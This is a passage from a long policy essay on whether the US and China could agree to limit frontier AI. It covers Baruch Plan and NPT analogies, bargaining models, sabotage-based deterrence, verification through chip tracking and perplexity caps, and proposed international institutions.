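American officials in 1946 behaved like a leader with a high p. Many relied on Groves's estimate of a long monopoly and also expected to stay ahead by speeding up American research. The physicist Edward Teller thought the United States could build a far more powerful thermonuclear bomb. George Kennan thought that diplomacy, conflict or even a Soviet collapse might slow or stop the Soviet program. Zaidi and Dafoe write that most policymakers looked no more than about a decade ahead, so the danger of a long arms race, which is part of q, had little effect on them.

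The model explains Stalin's refusal less well, since it predicts that a follower would gladly sign. He refused partly because the American terms were worth much less than 60 to him. They required him to reveal his resources first, and his advisers expected Americans to dominate the Authority. He also thought he could catch up with the American program or compensate with larger conventional forces. Both governments were therefore optimistic about their chances in a race and did not fear it very much.

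By the 1960s the balance had changed. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND trace the NPT to the superpowers' mutual vulnerability. In the model, mutual vulnerability means a high q, and neither side could expect a victory worth having. Each superpower needed enough weapons to destroy the other, but their arsenals did not have to be equal.

The NPT is an imperfect test of this parity argument, though, because it required much more of other countries than of the superpowers. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, thought eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973, including Sweden, Japan and Germany, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. He thought the cost of a bomb might then fall by a factor of two to five. Both superpowers would have lost influence in that case, whichever was ahead. Serious talks began in Geneva in 1965, and the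 resulting treaty left both arsenals in place. It therefore supports the idea that rivals can agree to keep a dangerous technology from others, but it is weaker evidence on whether they will give it up themselves.

Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" would mean and see the benefits of collective restraint. Deterrence theorists considered a nuclear balance stable if each side could retaliate after an attack, but nobody has an equally clear test for AI.

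If close races are the most dangerous, as in Stafford and colleagues' model, the danger of a race (q) depends on A's chance of winning (p). Suppose q is 0.3 in an even race but only 0.1 when p is 0.8. With that lead, A expects 72 from racing and refuses to sign. If q had stayed at 0.3, A would have expected 56 and signed. Assuming a constant q can therefore overstate a clear leader's willingness to sign. As the follower catches up, an agreement becomes easier to reach, but racing without one becomes more dangerous.

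The result about safety research also complicates the model. If better safety methods seem to lower the risk q, racing looks more attractive and an agreement less so. But if developers respond by deploying immature systems sooner, the true q may not fall, and governments would have given up an agreement without becoming safer.

### American and Chinese positions in 2026

In the first half of 2026, the Trump administration spoke as if it led the AI race and expected to win. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first warfighting force". In March, the White House called "global AI dominance" the national strategy and asked Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI. In May, Trump postponed an executive order on government review of advanced models because, he said, "we're leading China" and he did not want to get in the way. On June 2, he signed a weaker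 order asking some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. Ferguson collects these statements in a paper dated June 2.

Fear of catastrophe did not lead the administration toward shared control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that someone could use biological data to create something "10 times worse than Covid", but he also said it would be "game over" if the United States did not win in AI. He saw losing the race as a greater danger than competing in it. According to the table, that belief could still support an equal treaty at p = 0.7, but only if Washington trusted Beijing to keep it.

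A leading country that fears the race but not losing it would prefer an equal treaty only if it thought the race was quite dangerous. If American officials put their chance of winning at 80 percent, and losing would do them no harm, they would need to see at least a 25 percent chance that the race ruins both countries before they chose the treaty. Brundage might persuade them that the risk is that high, since he argues that competition leads developers to neglect safety and makes accidents, misuse and war more likely. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, because it would shorten the period in which rivals must guess each other's abilities. Officials who agree with her would have less reason to slow down.

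Beijing's position is harder to establish from the public record. Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, called in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* for more work on "potential risks from frontier technologies" and for special protection of strategic assets. Concern about AI's risks could make a government more willing to negotiate, but a security minister who wants to protect strategic assets may be reluctant to let foreign inspectors near them.

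Ferguson argues that China should negotiate now because it is behind. He writes that the Soviets were not ready to discuss limits on strategic weapons until they had caught up, but that it is too dangerous for China to wait. He points to Mythos, an Anthropic model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system widely used for security. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. Ferguson thought Beijing would have reason to fear an American cyberattack until they did.

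China's weakness gives it a reason to sign, but in the model the obstacle is the country in the lead. Ferguson suggests that Washington has a reason to sign too, because a frightened China might act first. China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and so gain influence over TSMC, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips. The United States would have to respond after depleting its munitions in the war with Iran. If American leaders believed this, they would raise their estimate of q. But Ferguson infers China's fears from its situation and cites no Chinese plan of this kind, and he acknowledges that most experts think such a crisis is further off than he does.

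He would like the two countries to use their dominance in AI to keep models as capable as Mythos away from everyone else, much as the superpowers did with the bomb. Fearon also sees a possible common interest in keeping AGI from terrorists, though he expects AGI's peaceful value to make this extremely difficult. Such an agreement would require less trust between the two governments than joint control, because each could keep its own frontier models. China would still have to stop its companies from publishing the weights of some of their best models, and it might reasonably suspect that Washington's real aim was to protect American sales.

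A more pessimistic analysis from NIPP, an American security policy research institute, describes the two countries' goals for the world order as "fundamentally at odds". If each government dislikes what the other would do with shared power, joint control may be worth less than 50 to both. With w at 100, no risk of ruin and no cost to losing, no side payment could then make a deal better than racing for both. A higher q, a smaller prize or a large enough cost to losing could change that.

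### Companies with their own stakes

Ferguson describes a race among about five companies, perhaps only two, alongside the race between the superpowers. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had no equivalent in the Baruch negotiations. A company can lose to a domestic rival even if its country wins. If the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning and two American companies are equally placed, each has only a 40 percent chance. A company might therefore gain more than Washington from a treaty that also held back its domestic rival. But if the treaty moved the company's best models to an international laboratory, it might have very little left.

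Companies also influence what their governments want. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in about a year and argues that AI rules would help China take the lead. In May 2026, Anthropic urged Washington to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and acting against distillation. The company estimated that stronger restrictions would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. A longer lead could leave more time for safety work, but it would also raise p and give Washington less reason to share control.

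A government that cannot bind its own companies will struggle to make a credible promise to a rival. With voluntary reviews and no dedicated regulator, an American president could sign a treaty and still lack the means to enforce it at home. China would then have to trust several American companies as well as the American government.

In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI through watermarks, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join to charge governments higher prices, keep access to valuable markets and get public help with compliance costs. These incentives are plausible because they don't require companies to put the common good before profit. But the cartel would mainly make military systems easier to recognize, and its members could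 keep racing to build better ones.

### Deterrence in place of an agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hatz summarizes, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that fear of sabotage could restrain states without a treaty on joint control. They call this deterrent "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM). They also call for keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors and making America more competitive.

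In the model, let s be the probability that a rival wrecks a winning project. Ignoring the risk of ruin, racing is then worth (1 − s)pw to A. Even with p at 0.9, an s of 0.5 cuts A's expected gain from 90 to 45, less than joint control offers. A credible threat of sabotage could therefore make a confident leader willing to sign a treaty, or to hold back if there were none. The main attraction of MAIM is that neither side has to trust the other's promises.

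It does require each side to judge when the other has gone too far. Kreps expects an "extended period of technological ambiguity" before AGI, with a high risk of miscalculation. In another chapter of her collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A government might attack because it feared a rival would soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces, even if no AI could actually do that. A rival that bluffed about its progress to impress investors or frighten enemies could also provoke an attack.

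A state could also try to escape the threat of sabotage. Mueller lists ways to prevent attacks on AGI projects, including hardening and hiding facilities, threatening retaliation, and offering transparency or shared technology. Hardening and hiding facilities would weaken MAIM if it worked, and so would threatening retaliation, because it would deter the sabotage MAIM depends on. Baum and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, even suggest that threats to retaliate for attacks on AI infrastructure could help rival AI powers coexist. Covert sabotage might avoid retaliation because the victim could not prove who was responsible, but the victim might also blame the wrong country.

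Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons also suggests that, if AGI would not let its owner escape nuclear retaliation, a state that attacked a nuclear power's data centers would risk nuclear war to prevent a smaller danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's case is stronger if superintelligence could give one state lasting dominance, since rivals might then accept enormous risks to prevent that.

If sabotage failed, MAIM could lead to a preventive war. In Fearon's 1995 model, a declining state may attack even if it does not expect an invasion, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to AI and argues that commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. No state has yet faced the choice these theories describe, so the size of that risk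 is unknown.

Brundage would use threats to enforce agreed rules. He distinguishes a pre-emptive strike, which is more likely without agreed standards, from a threat against a state that has clearly violated them. He wants a specified trigger for each response, from withholding chips to trade embargoes and, in extreme cases, military action. This would reduce the guesswork in MAIM, but the two governments would first have to negotiate the rules and triggers.

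## Whether an AI agreement could be verified

Brundage's triggers would restrain a government only if its rival could tell when it had crossed one. A state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side's inspectors in, yet states have refused even when they had nothing to hide. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, therefore only partly accounts for why arms control is rare.

### Access that reveals too much

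In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute these refusals to what inspectors would learn beyond whether a state is complying. Proposed inspections of Soviet plants raised the same problem in 1946. A deal must therefore let the inspecting state learn enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret, and the other may respond with sanctions, an arms buildup or war. All of this consumes resources, so a deal that avoids it leaves a surplus to share. If spies and satellites would catch cheating often enough, the two states can make a "closed deal" without inspections. Otherwise they need an "open deal", in which the state that might arm gives its rival access. An online appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results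 still hold.

One surprising result is that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could admit enough inspectors to make cheating hopeless and lose nothing by it. On this account, distrust prevents arms control only when the inspections needed to overcome it would themselves endanger the inspected state.

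Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on three settings whose arms races account for almost 40 percent of world military spending over two centuries. One was Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The most contested sites were Saddam Hussein's palaces, where he lived, and the office that concealed the weapons programs and ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think that full access would have prevented the war. This is uncertain, because the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam and might not have been satisfied with proof that he had disarmed.

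The evidence from the years between the world wars is clearer. The great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors. France insisted on inspections and Britain refused, partly because they would have exposed how low British stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight at all, and calls this a political choice. The naval treaties suggest that some agreements may instead lack inspectors because the parties could check compliance from outside.

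Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could lose track of at night. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology and radar. In the second round, it asked for access to just one production site. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was banned, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles also made there. American officials knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders had decided that their military resisted inspectors mainly to cover up waste and incompetence.

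### How likely detection has to be

The payoffs from the earlier bargaining example show both sides of the trade-off. Joint control is worth c = 60 to a country, and winning the race is worth w = 100. Suppose that a country which cheats wins if nobody notices, that inspectors catch it with probability d, and that a caught cheat ends up with 20. Compliance pays if

60 ≥ 100(1 − d) + 20d,

which means d must be at least 0.5. Inspectors would not have to be very good. They would only have to catch a cheat half the time.

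More intrusive checks raise d, but they may also lower c, because a country that has exposed its secrets gets less out of the deal. In an even race, where racing is worth 50, the figures might look like this:

| Checks (invented values) | d | Value of complying | Value of cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and declarations | 0.3 | 60 | 76 | Cheating pays |
| Sealed monitoring devices in declared data centers | 0.6 | 55 | 52 | The deal holds |
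| Inspectors anywhere, at any time | 0.9 | 45 | 28 | Neither country signs, since racing is worth 50 |

If the sealed devices also lowered the value of complying to 45, no row in the table would work. Vaynman and Volpe call this kind of situation a "dead zone."

The timing of detection matters too. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after the model is finished, being caught may still be worth 50 to the cheat, and d then has to reach 0.8. If being caught is worth more than 60, even certain detection will not deter anyone. Nuclear inspectors have some time to act, because a state that diverts uranium still has to turn it into a bomb. Someone who has finished training a model can copy it the same day.

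### Three inspections or seven

Nobody can measure how much doubt about compliance a government should accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates this with the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so suspicious tremors would have to be inspected on site. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, but the number of inspections came to represent the whole dispute.

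An invented example shows why experts could not have settled how many inspections would be enough. Suppose 30 tremors a year look suspicious and inspectors choose among them at random. If one of the 30 is a secret test, three inspections have a 10 percent chance of finding it and seven have a 23 percent chance. If five are secret tests, the chance of finding at least one rises to 43 percent with three inspections and 76 percent with seven. Whether three would be enough depends on how many tests a cheating country would need and how much one undetected test would matter, which are judgments that seismologists could inform but not make.

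Politicians also argued over a real method of evasion, which was to muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Daley, drawing on the historian Nancy Gallagher, writes that opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and treated any remaining chance of evasion as a reason to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. The two governments left underground tests, the kind that required inspectors, out of the treaty they signed that year.

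### Checking a country and checking a rival

Writers on AI often draw on IAEA safeguards and arms control verification without distinguishing between them, according to Panda and James McKeon. Safeguards apply to civilian nuclear programs inside states. Arms control verification takes place between states that have agreed to limit their forces, and each party judges whether the other is complying. This kind of verification has no standard form. The INF Treaty relied on very intrusive inspections, while the monitoring network for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works entirely from a distance.

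Under an agreement between the United States and China, each government would have to supervise its own companies and would want evidence that the other was doing the same. Although a regulator can make a domestic company open its records, no court can force Beijing to let Americans inspect a military data center. Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, although technology also limited what was possible.

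### From chips to inspections

The most detailed proposals for AI start from chips, the scarce input to frontier training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic. They would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Daley analyzes a milder arrangement in which the two countries need only declare runs above some threshold and let each other monitor them. This would give warning of a rival's progress without capping it. Together, the two proposals suggest a sequence of five steps:

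1. *Locate the chips.* Governments combine sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers to find existing chips, then track new ones from the factory.
2. *Declare large runs.* A developer reports any run above the threshold before it starts.
3. *Keep tamper-evident records.* Chips or data centers log what they do. One method is to compute a short digital fingerprint of each entry and include it in the next, so that anyone who alters an old entry spoils all the later ones.
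4. *Compare.* A jointly governed technical secretariat checks the records against the chip inventory and other monitoring. If a site's chips drew full power for a month but its logs show a week of work, someone has to explain the gap.
5. *Inspect anomalies.* The secretariat asks for managed access, meaning a visit under rules that protect unrelated secrets. The parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what follows from it.

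Inspectors would also have to tell training from ordinary use, since the same chips can do both. Cryptography may help. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that it used the right program and data, while revealing only the result. These techniques would serve roughly the same purpose in data centers as the sensor at the missile factory did under the INF Treaty.

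Finding the chips looks like the weakest step, especially if the compute limit is low. If the world has a million relevant chips and governments find 99 percent of them, the missing 10,000 could complete a run of 10^24 operations in three days at the chip speed assumed earlier, but would need more than nine months for 10^26. A higher limit is therefore much easier to check. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a cap of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden weapons would then make less difference. However, as the compute needed for a given capability falls, a high limit soon allows the models it was meant to prevent.

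Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, which is less visible than a data center. They would enforce this through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. Interviews can catch a careless researcher, but they are less likely to expose a secret government program whose staff were chosen for loyalty. One of the main challenges listed in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is the burden of proving a negative, such as the absence of secret research. One hidden project is enough to disprove compliance, and no number of clean inspections can fully rule one out. Scher and colleagues concede that their scheme could leak sensitive information and that advances in AI could weaken it.

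### Daley's warnings and Baker's conditions

Daley thinks that solving one verification problem can make another worse, and he gives three warnings.

He starts from Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, in which evidence of compliance also reveals secrets. To judge the size of a training run, monitors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the workload. That information would also show how quickly a country can mobilize its compute and which sites do national security work.

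He then warns that better analysis helps spies as much as inspectors. A rival might combine a series of harmless-looking reports with satellite images and information on power use and hiring to work out when a laboratory will finish its next model. It could also store the data until better AI can extract more from them, so the inspected country has to worry about what future tools could reveal.

The last warning comes from the test-ban talks. Domestic opponents of an agreement can turn any remaining doubt into a demand for more access. More access increases the fear of spying, so the inspected side restricts its data, which renews the doubt.

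Daley wants to slow this cycle with what he calls filterability, meaning that the inspected country should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He also wants both sides to test possible evasions together before their positions harden. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent, but it spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the verification system for the comprehensive test ban, and AI negotiators would have far less time.

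*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the more hopeful case, based on a review of three types of nuclear agreement. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI development on thousands of specialized chips would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators managed. To prepare, engineers need to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what the owners do with them, and governments need to set up an initial, incomplete system that they can expand quickly once they have the political will.

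Since then, most of the progress has been in engineering. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he says that protection against a hostile state remains conjecture. On July 28, 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo welcomed the request and said it believes that rules on AI development can be verified. The belief of people who work on the tools is some evidence, but much weaker evidence than a trial in which a skilled adversary tries to cheat. Daley's doubts do not refute Baker's conclusion, because it depends on preparations that governments have barely begun. The INF negotiators faced the same cycle of suspicion and escaped it by using a modest sensor and tolerating some undetected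 cheating.

### Compute as the thing to limit

A treaty also has to say what it limits. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) considers arms control for AI a category error, because arms control counts and caps weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over the inputs to it. The institute's own list of inputs weakens this objection, because it includes compute and chip factories, which are physical things that inspectors could count. But the institute is right that countries want these inputs for their whole economies.

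Coe and Vaynman mention that between the world wars, the great powers could have banned all mechanized vehicles, civilian and military. The ban would have been easy to check because nobody would have had to tell a truck from a troop carrier, but everyone would have lost the trucks. A compute limit that covers companies and armies alike would have the same advantage with a smaller loss, since it would leave most uses of AI alone.

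Another advantage of compute is that a large run's use of chips and power is visible before the model is finished. But any fixed compute threshold goes out of date. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel lower the threshold whenever a model matches an earlier one's test results with less compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already update thresholds without full parliamentary approval. Rivals would find it harder to update a shared threshold, because each revision would reopen negotiations and might favor one side.

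Developers can also improve a model without a larger training run, such as by letting it reason longer before answering. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this would undermine rules based on the scale of pretraining, the first stage of training. He also thought that scaling up pretraining might be yielding diminishing returns. OpenAI's results since early 2026 are evidence against that, but his warning about the rules still holds.

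### Perplexity as the thing to limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed measuring the result of pretraining instead of the compute that goes into it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A lower perplexity means better prediction. The model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of text, or token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the loss.

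*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's unpublished code, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 to 47 percent. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50 percent. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which he asks developers to set a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI to an agreed standard.

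Perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so the limit would not become obsolete in the same way as compute requirements fall. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it a good candidate for one such measure and quotes a commenter who thinks it is much better than compute alone. However, developers might reach a limit soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

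Kaplan, at Anthropic, raised three objections in December. His main one is that pretraining loss misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces his figures, which set the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
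|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but is less capable than o1 and o3. Kaplan also objects that developers could change the measured loss by changing how they organize training or format the test. He fears that a cap on pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

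Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress a perplexity cap would fail to prevent. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading closed models behave similarly, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure would carry over exactly, and developers under a cap would put more effort into improvements it didn't restrict. Still, halving the speed of progress would be a substantial effect for a limit on a single metric.

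The figures are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. If two models each give a sentence a probability of 1 in 1,024, the one that splits it into 5 tokens has a perplexity of 4 and the one that splits it into 10 has a perplexity of 2, even though both predicted the sentence equally well. Measuring per character would fix this. Choosing the test text is harder, because each company currently scores itself on its own private code. A shared public text could leak into training, and someone both sides trusted would have to keep a secret one.

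Perplexity has a more basic weakness in a treaty between rivals, because inspectors can't measure it without access to the model. Satellites and power meters can reveal a large data center, but not how well a model predicts text, and a government that hides a model will not report its score. Inspectors would still need to track chips to find undeclared training, and could use perplexity only to judge models that developers declare. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and he raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside companies. American companies might accept evaluators from their own government or from each other, but Chinese evaluators inside Anthropic, or American ones inside DeepSeek, would learn far more about the company than whether it was complying.

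## What institutions have been proposed, and the risk of too much central power

Inspectors have to report to an institution, and those proposed for AI differ mainly in how much they could order states to do. The table lists them from the design that takes the most authority from states to the one that takes the least.

| Design | Who decides | What it covers | How it enforces the rules | What members gain |
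|---|---|---|---|---|
| World authority | An assembly with weighted votes and no veto | The most capable AI everywhere | A global ban, with embargoes or force as a last resort | Dividends and a share of control |
| Two-power halt | The United States and China, each with a veto | Large training runs, chip clusters, some research | Inspections, sanctions, and in the end sabotage or strikes | Protection from a rival's superintelligence, and continued use of existing AI |
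| Joint project | Shareholder states, with 52 percent for the United States | Training above 10^27 operations | Exclusion from AI-related trade | Profits, votes and advanced chips |
| Inspectorate and chip agreement | National regulators, under an agency's eye | Frontier training and chip exports | Loss of access to chips | Chips and shared research |
| Certification | National regulators, which a world body audits | Safety standards for civilian AI | Loss of export markets | Access to those markets |

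The order depends somewhat on the country. In the joint project, for example, the United States would give up little, while its smaller partners would give up the right to build frontier AI on their own.

### A world authority and its convention

Guerreschi blames the veto for the failure of 1946, so he wants to design the new authority in a forum where no state has a veto. His model is the making of the US Constitution. In 1786, delegates from five states met at Annapolis and called for a larger convention, which wrote the Constitution in Philadelphia the next year. It took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. Guerreschi and Savio, in *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, suggest that as few as seven states could start a similar process for AI and attract others. Richer, more populous and more powerful states would have extra votes for a fixed number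 of years, while the world closed the gaps in literacy and internet access that Guerreschi says affect three billion people.

The fullest account of the resulting body is in the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"*, which Guerreschi wrote for an earlier campaign. One of the body's first jobs would be to define "safe AGI" in measurable terms, which means deciding how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. It might then keep exclusive control of the few most capable systems. Its laboratory would pool assets from member states and companies, raise money partly by selling licenses in advance, and pay dividends to states and directly to their citizens.

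The Philadelphia convention is a weaker precedent for AI governance than it may seem. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI* acknowledges that only about one adult in eight could vote at the time. The thirteen states had also just fought a war together and already shared a Congress. A bigger problem is that the Constitution bound only the states that ratified it. Virginia and New York ratified tenth and eleventh, and a union without them would have been barely workable. If an AI treaty took effect without the United States and China, it would leave out nearly all frontier AI.

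Guerreschi now accepts this and wants those two countries to lead. After a first roundtable in Washington in September, his Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI turned to private consultations on the treaty. It reported having working channels to four of the twelve people it thinks could influence Trump.

### A halt under two governments

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies on the kind of veto that Guerreschi wants to avoid. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would act only by consensus. Either member could overrule the technical body that runs the system day to day. Other countries could propose amendments and attend some meetings by invitation, but would have no vote unless the Council admitted them.

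States would accept more than limits on training runs. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, into a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Any run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site and could use only techniques from an approved list. People could keep using older models that companies have already published, but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations.

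Smaller countries would face strict enforcement under these rules, but the United States and China would not. An inspection of a suspicious site needs the Council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Their remaining checks on each other would be routine monitoring, their own spies, and the right of any member to take "Protective Actions," from cyber sabotage to military strikes, against a project aimed at superintelligence. Members would promise not to retaliate, though a government whose data center had just been bombed might not feel bound by that promise. The Council would review each action afterward, again by consensus.

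Scher and colleagues do not expect anyone to sign the full agreement soon, so they sketch six stages:

1. The two governments declare principles together, including a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI.
2. They exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them.
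4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They build it, with safeguards.

The first two stages would be useful even if the process went no further, because each government would know more about what the other was doing. The third stage is harder because both sides would have to agree to stop.

### One joint project

*An international project to develop AGI*, from the research organization Forethought, describes a project that would build AGI rather than prevent it. The project is modeled on Intelsat, the consortium that countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work. Members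 would need the project's approval to train models with more than 10^27 operations outside it.

The main attraction is that a developer with no close rival could pause for a few months at a dangerous point, which would be hard for a company in a race. Countries that stayed out but behaved well would still get a share of the profits, paid access to some models, and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty.

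Votes would be proportional to shares. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, and 23 percent would be for sale to later members and companies. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States and all the other founders would together have just enough to pass one, with 67 percent.

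But companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent of the vote, and could take every major decision alone. Forethought's summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty text omits this safeguard. The author calls the note a work in progress, and adding one sentence would fix the problem, but the omission shows how easily one government could control a body that appears to be shared.

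China could join only later, with a small share of the votes. It would probably see the project as an American monopoly with partners, and the author does describe it to Washington as a way to entrench American dominance. The project might slow the race among democracies but worsen the one with China.

Belfield also describes a joint project of the United States, its allies and companies, but he would start with a pilot and increase investment if it worked. He would then merge the remaining projects into it and leave agreements with adversaries until last.

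### Inspectors, chips and certificates

Belfield's two regulatory bodies would leave AI development where it is. Each country would regulate its own companies. An International AI Agency would check that these national systems worked and, like the IAEA, spread the technology's benefits. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that passed the agency's checks could import advanced chips. Every chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would inspect random samples to see whether the chips were where their owners said.

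This gives most countries a strong reason to join, since they can't make such chips themselves. China has much less reason, because it makes some of its own and already faces American export controls. Offering to lift those controls might tempt China, but the United States would then be helping its main rival catch up.

Civil aviation has a looser arrangement. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards but leaves national regulators to license pilots and ground aircraft. The organization audits those regulators, and countries can restrict airlines from places with poor oversight. Robert Trager and colleagues applied this model to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their proposed body would certify countries instead of companies, and members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries.

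Aviation reached this arrangement after a bolder proposal failed. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) recounts that many people in the 1930s wanted to put aircraft under international control and create an international air force, and that *The Economist* called the case "overwhelming" in 1933. The UN Charter of 1945 instead only asked members to agree on forces they would lend to the Security Council, and they have never concluded such an agreement.

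Certification suits airlines because they need access to foreign airports and regulators can learn from each crash. A secret military AI project doesn't need foreign customers, and Trager and colleagues left military AI out of their plan. Certification could raise the standard of ordinary commercial AI, but it would do little about the catastrophe Guerreschi and Scher have in mind.

### The bomb and world government

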